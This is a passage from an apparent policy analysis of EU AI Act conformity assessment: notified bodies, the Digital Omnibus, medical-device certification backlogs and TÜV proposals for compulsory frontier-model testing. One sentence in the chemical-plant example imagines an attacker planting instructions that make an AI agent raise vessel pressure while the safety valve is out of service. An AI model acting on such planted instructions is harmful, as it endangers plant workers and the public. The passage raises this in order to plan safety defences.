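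The Omnibus moved machinery from section A to section B of Annex I, outside the AI Act's direct requirements, and obliged the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. TÜV-Verband and DEKRA had opposed such moves in their open letter. The other eleven product laws in section A, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts, stayed there.

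### A frontier chat model

The model behind a leading chatbot is a general-purpose AI model, and the Act regulates such models separately from high-risk systems. Developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and must reduce any serious risks to society, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. Notified bodies have no role, and the models get no certificate or CE mark.

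Notified bodies can be involved when someone builds a high-risk system on top of the model. A software company that builds a CV-screening tool on it assesses that tool itself under Annex VI. If the model's developer sells, for example, a system that infers emotions from people's voices, the AI Office supervises that system and is responsible for any third-party assessment it needs.

The European Union requires the Commission to entrust the assessment to a notified body rather than have the AI Office's own staff do it. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the job immediately if it does the work badly. The developer pays the notified body directly but doesn't hire it, whereas a client usually does both. The rule affects few systems, because it excludes AI in the products listed in Annex I, and most uses listed in Annex III don't need a third-party assessment.

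### How an assessor becomes a notified body

An assessor gains the legal power to issue certificates under the Act in several steps:

1. A national accreditation body examines its competence and impartiality and accredits it.
2. The assessor applies to the notifying authority in its country, the public body responsible for approving assessors, and names the types of AI it wants to assess.
3. The authority checks it against the Act's conditions, including rules on independence, and designates it.
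4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object.
5. The Commission gives the body an identification number and adds it to a public list.

Assessors usually prove their competence through accreditation, but those without a certificate can submit other documentary evidence, according to Springlex's (2024) online copy of the Act. Other governments and the Commission have two weeks to object to an accredited body's notification, but two months if the body relies on other evidence.

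Accreditation bodies must also choose a standard for judging assessors, and for Annex VII they prefer ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. EA (2026), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, reasons that Annex VII goes beyond auditing a quality management system because it includes assessing technical documentation, which is part of product certification. For procedures based only on quality assurance, EA generally prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, with an added requirement that auditors know the product. The choice matters because an assessor that is only good at auditing processes should not qualify under ISO/IEC 17065. Some accreditation bodies objected that ISO/IEC 17065 does not cover testing, but EA disagreed because it requires certifiers to meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories.

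A common choice also means that assessors in different countries meet the same requirements for the same job. EA says that differing requirements would make accreditations hard to compare and competition unfair. Jacobs and colleagues note that EA's preferences are not legally binding, but EA has made them mandatory for accreditation since April 2023 unless a country's notifying authority has published a different choice. Jacobs and colleagues find the resulting requirements for assessors well suited to the AI Act. EA's preferred standard has less influence in medical devices, the field in which notified bodies already review the most AI, because authorities there do not use accreditation to establish assessors' competence.

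The European Union also limits what each notified body may assess, through a list of codes in a new Annex XIV. Some codes stand for product laws and three for types of biometric system. Others describe the technology, such as image and video processing, generative AI, or emerging types including AI agents. A body assessing face recognition would need the code for remote identification and, in most cases, the one for images and video. The codes should stop a company from certifying one kind of AI on the basis of long experience with another, provided that authorities check its competence in what each code covers.

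The Omnibus simplifies the application for companies that are already notified bodies. A body can submit a single application and go through one combined assessment for the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for such a procedure. A body with designations under several product laws applies only once for the AI Act, and the new designation covers all those laws. These changes provide much of the relief that TÜV-Verband had asked for.

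### Accreditation without designation

DEKRA has completed the first of these steps. On 10 March 2026, DEKRA (2026) announced that the Raad voor Accreditatie, the Dutch accreditation body, had accredited it for three kinds of biometric AI: remote identification, emotion recognition, and categorisation, which sorts people by physical or behavioural traits. It described itself as the first certification body to receive such an accreditation under the AI Act. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a "temporary accreditation" from the same body for the same three kinds. These make up the whole biometric heading of Annex III, the only part of that annex in which notified bodies have compulsory work.

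Most sellers of AI assessments lack an accreditation for this task, but having one does not give a company legal power. *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only notified bodies may perform conformity assessment under the AI Act. Neither DEKRA nor BSI announced a designation as a notified body along with its accreditation.

DEKRA's marketing blurs this distinction. Its customer page, *EU AI Act Accreditation*, describes the company as "authorized to perform conformity assessments" and promises an EU certificate after a successful assessment. A customer who bought the service before DEKRA's designation would get a useful practice assessment, but not the certificate that Annex VII requires. The page still gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline for biometric systems, 16 months earlier than the date that now applies.

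Customers can check whether a company is a notified body, because Article 35 of the Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of these bodies and the activities each may perform. A body not on the list cannot issue a valid certificate under Annex VII, whatever accreditation it holds.

### Dates and bottlenecks

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The new dates may still be too early for the assessors. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, estimates that designation procedures might not start until early 2027, because the EU and the member states first have to adopt implementing rules. If so, no assessor could join the Commission's list before 2027. Assessors of biometric systems would have less than a year to get designated and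 finish their first assessments, and those for medical devices would have about a year and a half. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and calls the likely result for medical devices a "failed implementation".

Team-NB's members would benefit from quick and simple designation, so they have a reason to stress the danger. They also have experience of a similar process under the current medical device rules. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that they gave the same warning in October 2025. One obstacle has shrunk since Team-NB made its estimate, because the list of codes, then a proposal, is now law. The Omnibus also allows assessors to apply at any time, so the remaining delay comes mainly from national administrations.

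The Omnibus temporarily lets notified bodies under the product laws assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act. Authorities must already have checked them against some of the Act's conditions on independence and competence as part of their existing designation. This keeps assessments from stalling, but a body could begin assessing AI based on a check that authorities designed mainly for devices.

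The length of this stopgap is unclear. Article 43 only sets 28 January 2028 as the deadline for these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, describes the power itself as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, when the Omnibus entered into force. If the recital is right, a body still awaiting designation would lose the power in January 2028, six months before the duties for medical devices begin and when manufacturers most need it. The article is binding and does not end the power on that date, so the better reading seems to be that these bodies keep it. A manufacturer planning a launch would still want the Commission to confirm this.

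Many systems will also avoid assessment for years because they are already on sale. The Act's high-risk rules don't apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers of other systems have an incentive to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes. Few developers of modern AI can keep a design unchanged for long, so how many systems stay exempt will depend largely on which updates the authorities consider significant.

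### Risky products outside the high-risk class

Article 43 does not cover some AI that could do serious harm, according to Jacobs and colleagues, because the Act takes its risk classes for products from other laws. If the law governing a product does not require a third-party assessment, AI inside the product is not classed as high-risk, and the manufacturer avoids both outside assessment and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

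Jacobs and colleagues' clearest example is custom-made medical devices. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, makers of these devices don't need a notified body, even in risk classes where other manufacturers do, unless the device is implantable and in class III, the highest class. Jacobs and colleagues describe custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where a wrong decision could kill a patient or cause irreversible harm. Such software is in class III but is not implantable, so no notified body has to examine it, and any AI in it falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class. Its maker does not even have to carry out the internal control that the Act requires of the maker of a CV-screening tool.

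The Omnibus does not close this gap. It adds a paragraph to Article 6 under which AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. That satisfies only one of the two conditions for AI in products. Most custom-made devices still don't meet the other, which is that the product must be subject to compulsory third-party assessment.

The gap may be small for now, because a custom-made device is made for a particular patient on a written prescription, while most medical software is sold in the same form to many hospitals. The device law's own safety rules also still apply. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that AI is well suited to personalised medicine, so the number of custom-made AI devices could grow. A short amendment could close the gap, for example by making AI high-risk whenever the device belongs to a class that normally needs a notified body.

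Their wider criticism is harder to address with an amendment. Most of the product laws predate the AI Act, and their risk classes do not account for what AI might do. A product placed in a low class because its ordinary version can do little harm generally stays there even if the manufacturer gives a safety function to an AI model. The AI Act acknowledges in a recital that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI. The machinery regulation requires a third-party assessment when self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, and the medical device rules contain similar arrangements, but most of the other product laws do not.

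Lawmakers reasonably wanted to spare manufacturers a second assessment of the same product, so they linked the classes. The link gives sensible results for many products, because a machine that can crush a hand is dangerous with or without AI. But it works badly where AI brings a new kind of risk, such as bias that gradually develops as a system learns from its users.

The Omnibus narrows the high-risk class in other ways. AI that only serves convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component. If a product needs an outside assessment only because it might cause radio interference, with no danger to health or safety, that assessment no longer makes its AI high-risk. Both exclusions remove systems in which an assessor would have had little of importance to check.

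A further change, which could have larger effects, requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already gives protection equal to or better than the AI Act's. Manufacturers can then set aside the Act's matching requirements, but the overall level of protection must not fall. For medical devices, the Commission's decision will determine how many of the Act's requirements a notified body still has to check.

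## The case for letting developers assess their own systems

Internal control is already the EU's general rule for high-risk AI outside regulated products, so people who defend self-assessment are mostly defending current law. *Recital 125*, one of the AI Act's explanatory passages, which the European Commission has copied online, gives lawmakers' reasons for the rule. It says that developing a procedure with outside assessors is important because high-risk systems are complex. But it limits that procedure's use "at least in an initial phase", because certifiers' experience so far is in product safety and AI outside products poses different risks.

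This is a fairly weak endorsement of self-assessment. Lawmakers argued that outside assessors were not ready, not that developers judge their own systems better. That reason will no longer apply once assessors have gained experience with AI, though they will gain it slowly in fields such as hiring and credit scoring, where the law does not require outside assessment.

In the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers added arguments about cost and competitiveness. According to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), they wanted to spare companies duplicate testing, documentation and assessment, and to lower compliance costs, especially for small firms and start-ups.

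### Who knows the system best

A developer chose the training data, saw earlier versions fail and can rerun any test at will. An outside assessor usually starts from documents the developer wrote. The Omnibus addresses this advantage in cases where a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a use.

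But the need for this rule also shows a weakness in the argument. A software firm that builds a CV-screening tool on a model bought from another company has to assess a system whose core it did not make. It may know little more about that model than a notified body would.

Assessors do lack experience with AI, and one of them has described the problem. In a position paper on the Omnibus, BSI (2026) points out that authorities checked whether staff at notified bodies for medical devices could assess devices, not AI. This admission is credible because it goes against BSI's interest in selling AI assessments. But developers do not necessarily have more experience with every kind of risk. A start-up that ranks job applicants, for example, may never have studied discrimination.

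The main objection to self-assessment is that nobody has a stronger interest in a pass than the developer. A developer's knowledge of its system protects the public only if the developer looks hard for faults and acts on them. Medical devices offer some indirect evidence on how well manufacturers judge their own readiness. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), funded by the European Commission, surveyed all the notified bodies for devices. In February 2026, 38 of the 52 bodies designated under the Medical Device Regulation estimated that at most half of the files they received were complete, before anyone had reviewed the content. An incomplete file does not mean an unsafe device, and some manufacturers may submit early and wait for questions. Still, under internal control a developer checks the same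 sort of file itself, with no notified body to return it if it is incomplete.

### Updates that outpace certificates

Getting a certificate can take longer than an AI model stays in use. Of the notified bodies that had certified a device maker's quality management system, 62% told the Austrian institute that a new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. When the body also had to certify the product, 51% gave the same range and 41% said it took longer. These times exclude the period between the manufacturer's application and the signing of a contract.

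Changes to certified products add to certifiers' workload. By February 2026, manufacturers had filed roughly 32,900 applications under the device regulation, of which 9,724 were for changes to existing certificates. AI developers update their products more often than most device makers, so the share of applications for changes could be higher for AI.

The AI Act's exemption for planned changes reduces the problem for routine retraining, but probably not for a switch to a different model. A developer that assesses its own system can test the new model the same week instead of waiting a year for a notified body. This is a clear advantage, provided that the developer does the tests.

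### Costs for small firms

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company has to write technical documentation and set up a quality management system whether it sells ten copies of its software or ten thousand, so the cost per sale is higher for small firms. The European Commission also says, in its explanation of the Omnibus proposal, that the burden falls disproportionately on smaller companies. This could affect many clients, judging by the medical-device market, where about 65% of the device makers counted in Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) are micro or small enterprises.

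Reliable cost figures for AI are scarce. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses, public administrations and the public between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. This estimate covers the whole package, including changes to registration and staff training, so it can't be used to work out what one outside assessment costs. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment, saying it had no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

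Lawmakers can also cut costs without removing the assessor. Under the Omnibus, small and medium-sized firms may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Most of these firms may also simplify parts of their quality management system.

### The queue for medical devices

The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, is the best available test of whether compulsory outside assessment creates a bottleneck. Manufacturers needed new certificates for devices they were already selling, and notified bodies needed new designations before they could issue them. In the table, the numbers of notified bodies come from Team-NB, and the running totals of applications and certificates come from the Austrian institute.

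| Date | Bodies designated by the end of the previous year | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 18 | 1,840 | 224 |
| April 2022 | 25 | 6,188 | 1,069 |
| March 2023 | 36 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 42 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 50 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The gap between applications and certificates grew from about 1,600 in February 2021 to about 18,000 in June 2025, then fell to about 14,900. This is only a rough measure of the queue, because some applications were refused or withdrawn and one application can lead to several certificates. More than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were also due to expire while the backlog was still growing, according to McCarty (2022) in *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing*. Citeline's *Latest Numbers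 Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* says notified bodies long had more work than their resources allowed, until the EU gave manufacturers more time.

The shortage has since eased. In 65% of cases, manufacturers now get a signed contract within two months of applying, though 1,325 files took more than six months. Notified bodies gave the Austrian institute 524 reasons for refusing applications, of which only 30 were insufficient resources. The refusal figures are weaker evidence, because a body short of staff can accept an application and let it wait.

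Some notified bodies now have too little work. Team-NB's members employed 8% fewer assessors in 2025 than the year before and used 21% fewer subcontractors, the first fall in staff in over ten years. Team-NB said that bodies had laid people off because submissions were falling, and that some might close (Eglovitch, 2026, *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*). It expected submissions to keep falling until lawmakers vote on a revision of the device rules. Training a replacement takes 12 to 18 months, so a new rush of applications would produce another queue. Repeatedly changing the rules may therefore damage capacity as much as demanding too much at once.

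### What happened to the products

Several surveys suggest that the device rules cost Europe products and research:

- More than half of device companies in the EU reduced their range and 17% stopped making devices entirely, according to RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment*, an account of research that the consultancy EY did for the Commission in 2023 and 2024.
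- Fewer manufacturers now launch in the EU first. The number fell by 33% among large device makers and 19% among small and medium-sized ones, according to Citeline's *Study*. The figures come from a survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, which covered 138 device manufacturers, as Law (2025), in *New report reveals ongoing industry challenges around EU’s IVDR and MDR compliance*, reports.
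- In a survey by four industry associations, 53% of respondents had cut research projects over five years because of the rules, according to VDGH's *MDR und IVDR bremsen Innovationen*. The associations surveyed 267 companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, according to The FDA Group's *New MDR/IVDR Survey Finds Europe’s MedTech Innovation Engine is Slowing*.

Two of these surveys come from associations that campaign for lighter rules, and companies with a grievance are more likely to answer. None of the results separates the effect of waiting for a notified body from the effect of fees, paperwork or stricter demands for clinical evidence. The stricter rules were meant to remove devices whose makers could not show that they worked, and some of the lost devices may be of this kind. But the study for the Commission had similar results to the industry's surveys, so the loss of products is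 probably real, even if its size and main cause are uncertain.

The figures on first launches also seem to conflict with the claim that small firms suffer most, because large firms moved away from Europe more than small firms did. This is probably because large firms can more easily launch in the United States first, while a small European firm has to pay the cost or give up the product.

The critics mostly want outside assessment to work better. MedTech Europe (2025) asks for faster, cheaper and more predictable certification. EANM (2026), an association of nuclear medicine specialists, calls certification "overly complex, time-consuming and expensive", particularly for software. But it welcomes the regulation's contribution to patient safety and wants notified bodies to have more capacity. *MDR Burden Weighs on Digital Health Manufacturers* reports that digital health companies surveyed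 by Svempe (2026) mainly asked for help with certification, funding for it, and reimbursement.

AI assessors should face a smaller rush at first than device assessors did. The AI Act exempts most systems already on the market, whereas the device regulation required new certificates for old products. Most uses in Annex III also don't need a notified body. The device experience is therefore a stronger argument against suddenly extending outside assessment to hiring, credit and education than against the limited role notified bodies have now.

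### Policing after sale

Supporters of internal control can also argue that a developer that assesses itself still faces scrutiny. It signs a declaration under its own responsibility, authorities can demand its documents and fine it, and people it harms may sue. A company that expects to be fined or sued for its mistakes has a reason to look for them before launch.

Self-assessment works best when harm is visible. If a pressure vessel bursts, investigators will look for whoever approved it. But a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the application low, or that it did the same to others of the same age or sex. Few applicants will sue, so authorities have to find the fault themselves.

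Market surveillance authorities need to know which systems exist before they can check them. The Commission proposed that developers who exempt their own systems from the high-risk class should no longer have to register them in the EU database. Parliament and the Council kept a simplified registration, which they considered crucial for market surveillance.

Member states have been slow to set up their national authorities, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Resources are limited at EU level too. The Commission estimated that its AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other work, to supervise the AI systems the proposal assigned to it and to run a supervised testing programme. For comparison, the 41 notified bodies in Team-NB's survey employ the equivalent of 3,358 full-time staff to assess medical devices. A surveillance authority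 needs fewer people because it doesn't examine every product, but fines deter developers only if they think someone might check.

Late appointments also delay outside assessment, because member states have to appoint the authorities that designate the assessors. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind schedule. Without a working authority, internal control lets unchecked products onto the market, while compulsory outside assessment keeps even good ones off it. People could die because a tool that finds tumours is delayed, but delaying a CV-screening tool mostly costs the seller money, and employers can still read applications themselves. On this point, the case for internal control is weakest for some of the uses to which the Act applies it, such as CV screening.

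### What BSI recommended to avoid another queue

During the Omnibus talks, BSI proposed ways to build up capacity for AI assessments without repeating the trouble with medical devices. Lawmakers accepted much of this:

| BSI's recommendation | What the Omnibus does |
|---|---|
| Let notified bodies keep reviewing and testing the datasets behind AI in products | Keeps this power |
| Treat AI designation as an extension of an existing one, and check only the added AI skills | Lets bodies reuse documents, but they must meet all the Act's conditions |
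| Give notified bodies flexibility over when they seek designation | Sets a deadline of 28 January 2028 for existing product assessors |
| Fix the dates for high-risk duties instead of tying them to the completion of standards | Fixes them in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Leave the product laws in section A of Annex I | Does so, except for machinery |

BSI argued that uncertain dates discourage assessors from investing in staff, and that a forced deadline for designation could strain resources and lower the quality of assessments. So it wanted firm dates for its future clients and flexible ones for itself, which suits its business. But device assessors did lay off staff when demand fell while companies waited for new rules, which supports BSI's point about uncertain dates.

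The single application for designation, one of the shortcuts, may not help where it is most needed. It is available only if the product law provides for it, and BSI pointed out that the Medical Device Regulation doesn't, because applicants must specify activities defined in that regulation.

Lawmakers are now revising that regulation. Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the Commission's December 2025 proposal would abolish the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable. In *Medizinprodukte* (July 2026), TÜV-Verband objects that the reform would largely end unannounced audits. When the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Its members sell those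 checks, but broad exemptions would reduce the AI Act's role in the field where notified bodies already review the most AI.

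## The case for the established testing companies

The companies' basic objection to internal control is that a developer can't be neutral about its own product. In its position paper for the final negotiations on the AI Act, *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), TÜV-Verband argued that only independent testing rules out the provider's conflicts of interest. But this argument equally supports using specialist evaluators or a public institute, since they didn't build the system either. The established testing companies say they should do the job because they are already accredited, are liable for their mistakes, know the places where AI will run, have staff in many countries and routinely return to check again.

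They can also point to public trust. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 people in Germany aged 16 and over, in which 55% said they would trust independent testing organisations most with safety tests of AI, and 6% named the manufacturers. The polling institute forsa ran the survey for the TÜV companies. The gap is too wide to be explained by who commissioned the survey, though the word "independent" in the answer probably raised the 55% figure. This trust makes a TÜV seal valuable, but people formed it through the companies' work on cars and lifts, and it doesn't show that the companies are good at testing AI.

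### Accreditation, liability and repeat checks

TÜV-Verband's *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026) describes accreditation as one of the pillars of the EU's system for safe products. An accredited company has had to satisfy a public-interest body that it is impartial, and it can lose its accreditation. An established company also has more to lose than a young firm that only tests AI, because a scandal over one AI certificate could drive away clients who need their lifts and boilers inspected.

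Accreditation applies to a named task, however. The accreditations that DEKRA and BSI announced under the AI Act cover three kinds of biometric system. The Act has no conformity assessment for frontier models, so it gives accreditation bodies no procedure against which to judge testers of those models. For now, a TÜV company that tests a frontier model is in much the same position as a specialist evaluator, apart from its long experience of working under accreditation rules.

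The argument from liability has a similar limit. Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their member state takes on the liability. This gives insurers a reason to check how careful the assessor is, and an injured person may have someone to sue besides the manufacturer. This works reasonably well for a pressure vessel, because investigators can compare the broken weld with the weld described in the file. Someone harmed by a general-purpose model would have to show that the assessor missed a fault it should have found, which is hard without an agreed list of tests. The insurance requirement also applies only to notified bodies, which have no role in assessing frontier models.

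Repeat checks carry over better to AI. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Jürgens, 2026), an article in the German weekly Die Zeit, gives the example of Germany's two-yearly car inspection, which annoys drivers but lets them get into a car without much fear. AI would need much more frequent inspections. Its assessors need a right to return, which a software firm has no obligation to grant if it buys only a single test before launch. The testing companies are used to contracts that include this right.

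### Size and experience

TÜV Rheinland's *KI-Systeme effektiv absichern* (2025) reports that the company has 27,000 employees in about 50 countries and revenue of more than €2.7 billion. This reach is useful for AI inside machines, because somebody has to visit the factory or hospital, see how staff use the system and check whether the emergency stop works. The laboratories are useful too. Jürgens describes TÜV testers throwing hailstones at solar panels, exposing batteries to extreme heat and driving over charging cables to see how much crushing they can take. A driverless delivery vehicle needs physical tests like these as well as software tests.

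Very little of this helps with testing a chatbot. The number of offices hardly matters, because a tester can reach the model over the internet from anywhere and one good team can test it for every country. The useful figure would be how many of the 27,000 employees can test an advanced model.

The companies have some direct experience with AI. TÜV Rheinland sells penetration tests of systems built on large language models, in which its staff attack a client's system with permission to find weak spots. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems* (2023) traces the company's work on AI back to 2020, when it published what the company calls the world's first test catalogue for AI applications, and refers to considerable experience in auditing machine learning models since then. That is a head start over companies that began after the AI Act. But the 2020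 catalogue was published two years before ChatGPT, so it could not have been designed for today's chatbots and agents.

### TÜV AI.Lab and its three certificates

TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen own TÜV AI.Lab, which they set up in October 2023 to work out how to test AI. TÜV SÜD says the lab's task is to put the legal requirements for AI into practice. The lab develops measurable criteria for conformity and matching test methods, and contributes to technical standards.

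It makes sense for the companies to develop criteria jointly, because if each invented its own, developers could shop around for the easiest, and certificates from different TÜVs would mean different things. But the venture's owners will sell assessments that use its methods, so when TÜV SÜD calls it independent, that can't mean independent of the testing industry. Any standard the venture helps write may also determine how much testing its owners can sell. This arrangement is normal, since standards committees in every industry depend on such expertise, but the other committee members should know who owns TÜV AI.Lab.

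Its main product so far is a joint certification programme, which the TÜV companies will open to all clients in 2027. Clients can choose between three certificates, which Hesse describes:

| Certificate | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Checks basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk class |
| AI Risk Coverage | Evaluates the risks of a specific use, and checks through documents and site visits how the provider limits them |
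| AI Assurance | Also tests selected properties of the system, such as how it copes with unexpected inputs |

AI Assurance is the only one of the three that is described as including tests of the system's properties, so a buyer who wants evidence about behaviour has to look for that name. The programme is still clearer than the single seals sold so far, because the certificate's name gives some idea of what the assessor did.

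Three organisations took part in the pilot: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, and CoPilot Pflege, from the care sector. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* (2026) calls the pilot a success. A trial with three volunteers can show that a procedure is workable, but three is far too few to establish whether it separates safe systems from unsafe ones. The TÜV companies still intend to use what they learned to finish the criteria.

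The programme is based on the idea that an assessor should judge a system where people use it. TÜV-Verband argues that anyone who uses AI in a factory, or relies on it for advice about care, has to know what it can do under those conditions. The companies now make the same argument about the most advanced models, where it is harder to defend.

### The demand for compulsory tests of frontier models

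On 21 September 2026, TÜV-Verband called for compulsory tests of frontier models before developers may put them on the market. It suggested that authorities, or independent testing organisations with a public mandate, could carry out the tests. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, argued that recent safety incidents had shown how dangerous new models can be. A news agency had reported the demand four days earlier in *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle*, adding that it isn't enough to involve testers only while a model is in development.

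TÜV-Verband's proposal goes well beyond the AI Act, which doesn't require outside approval of a frontier model before its release. The proposal would presumably make a developer wait for a test result. If that took as long as getting a medical-device certificate, many models would be obsolete by then. For the proposal to work, the tests would have to take only weeks or begin well before the planned release.

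The best reason to test models before release is that some releases can't be undone. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published a model's parameters for download, nobody can recall the copies. Even a model on the developer's servers can do a lot of harm in the days before anyone notices a flaw, because the flaw is present for all users from the first day. A car maker, by contrast, can recall a faulty series while most of the cars are still working safely.

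TÜV-Verband's other demands make the proposal look less like a bid for business. The association wants international agreements that lead to binding safety rules, stronger market surveillance in the EU, and resources for the AI Office in Brussels and the AI Safety and Security Institute in Berlin, which the German government decided to establish in June 2026, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues report. The two public bodies could end up doing the tests that TÜV-Verband's members would otherwise sell.

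### The white paper of November 2026

TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab expanded the demand into a white paper, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*. On TÜV-Verband's page for the paper, the two organisations ask for independent tests, for Europe to build its own testing expertise, and for an internationally binding safety framework. According to *Frontier-KI*, a 3 November article in *manage it*, a German magazine for IT managers, they propose a new structure for testing and supervision that would let Germany and Europe judge the risks of advanced AI for themselves, including those of models developed elsewhere.

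Assessors would examine a model during development, before release, and while it is in operation. Each stage makes up for a weakness of the others. During development, an assessor can find a dangerous ability while the developer can still change the training, and before an agent can do damage outside its test environment. But the model will change before release, so somebody has to test the final version. No test before release can cover everything that millions of users will try, so assessment also has to continue while the model is in operation.

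The white paper also calls for assessors to examine the model's capabilities, the safeguards around it and the real conditions in which people use it. The TÜV organisations want these judged together, and a test of the model alone covers only part of that. For AI in industrial plants, transport or the energy supply, independent testing organisations would contribute their knowledge of safety in those industries. TÜV-Verband's proposal in September left open whether authorities or mandated testing organisations would test the models themselves.

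Access is likely to be the first practical problem. In its 2023 paper, TÜV-Verband wanted assessors to see source code and training data. This would be a strange place to start with a frontier model. Assessors would learn little from the code about how the model behaves, because the behaviour comes from training, and no team could read all the training data. An assessor needs to run the model many times, ideally also with some safeguards switched off, to find out what it can do if someone gets round them. A foreign developer might refuse such access. The EU could then keep the model off its market, which would put pressure on the developer, but it would also deprive European users of the model and wouldn't protect them from someone misusing it abroad.

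### What knowledge of an industry adds

The companies' most distinctive argument is that they know the machines, vehicles and hospitals in which AI will run. A chemical plant shows how they could combine this knowledge with tests of an AI model. Suppose the operator lets an AI agent adjust the pressure in a vessel 1,000 times a day, and tests of the model find one dangerously wrong command in 10,000. The agent will give such a command about once every ten days, so nobody should allow this on the basis of the model test alone.

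An engineer who inspects pressure vessels would ask what happens after the agent sends a wrong command. The vessel has a mechanical relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the software does. If the agent sends a wrong command about once every 10 days and the valve fails to open once in 1,000 times, the pressure becomes dangerous about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. The engineer may still find that too often, and would know to fit a second valve or limit how far the agent can change the pressure in one step. Neither remedy involves changing the model, and a specialist in language models might not think of either.

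The figures are invented, but safety engineers normally reason this way. The method needs both kinds of knowledge, because the engineer gets a starting error rate from the model test and the tester relies on the engineer to know which errors matter.

The calculation also assumes that the valve and the agent fail independently. This is true of simple mechanical parts, but not if the agent also schedules the valve's maintenance, or if an attacker plants instructions that make the agent raise the pressure while the valve is out of service. Engineers have long experience with parts that fail at random, but less with a component that someone can cause to fail through instructions at the worst moment. Industry knowledge is therefore necessary for AI in a plant, but the old methods need some revision.

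A frontier model itself isn't tied to one plant that an assessor could inspect. The developer releases it for coding, tutoring, medical questions and whatever else users think of, so an assessor can't follow each error to its consequences. Some of the gravest risks don't arise through any product that the companies certify. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, names offensive cyber capabilities and help with weapons of mass destruction among the subjects it wants Germany's new institute to study. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, an assessor needs biologists and security clearance, and experience of inspecting lifts doesn't help. The companies' knowledge of power stations could help to estimate how much damage a cyberattack would do, but testing whether the model can carry out the attack requires different skills.

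The domain argument is therefore strong for AI in a known product but weak for the underlying model. The white paper partly reflects this, since it gives the testing organisations their clearest role in specific industries. Whether they should also test the models remains an open question. They have no special knowledge of models, so their general strengths, such as experience with accreditation and repeat visits, would have to make up for that.

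### Who would gain and who would pay

TÜV-Verband's members stand to gain from these proposals. Stenkamp, whom the association elected president in 2026, is also chief executive of TÜV NORD, which co-owns TÜV AI.Lab and could bid for the work. The association has been open about its commercial hopes. In late 2024, its representative Joachim Bühler called for a "standardised leading market for AI testing and certification", according to the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung.

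The companies would do well out of the white paper's division of labour even if public bodies did all the model tests. Only a handful of developers make frontier models, but thousands of factories, hospitals and transport operators may build systems on top of them, and each system could need an assessor who knows the industry. Most of the money is probably in assessing those systems, which makes it easier for the companies to be relaxed about who tests the frontier models.

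Under a public mandate, an authority rather than the developer would choose the assessor and could replace it. If the state also paid, a testing company would no longer have to worry about losing the developer as a client, though it would want to keep the state as one and might be tempted to find reasons for more testing. But a mandate doesn't by itself determine who pays. When the Commission entrusts a notified body with an assessment under the AI Act, the developer still pays. For frontier models, lawmakers could instead charge all developers a levy and have the authority pay assessors from it, so that no assessor was paid directly by the company whose model it was testing.

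## The case for specialist evaluators and public institutes

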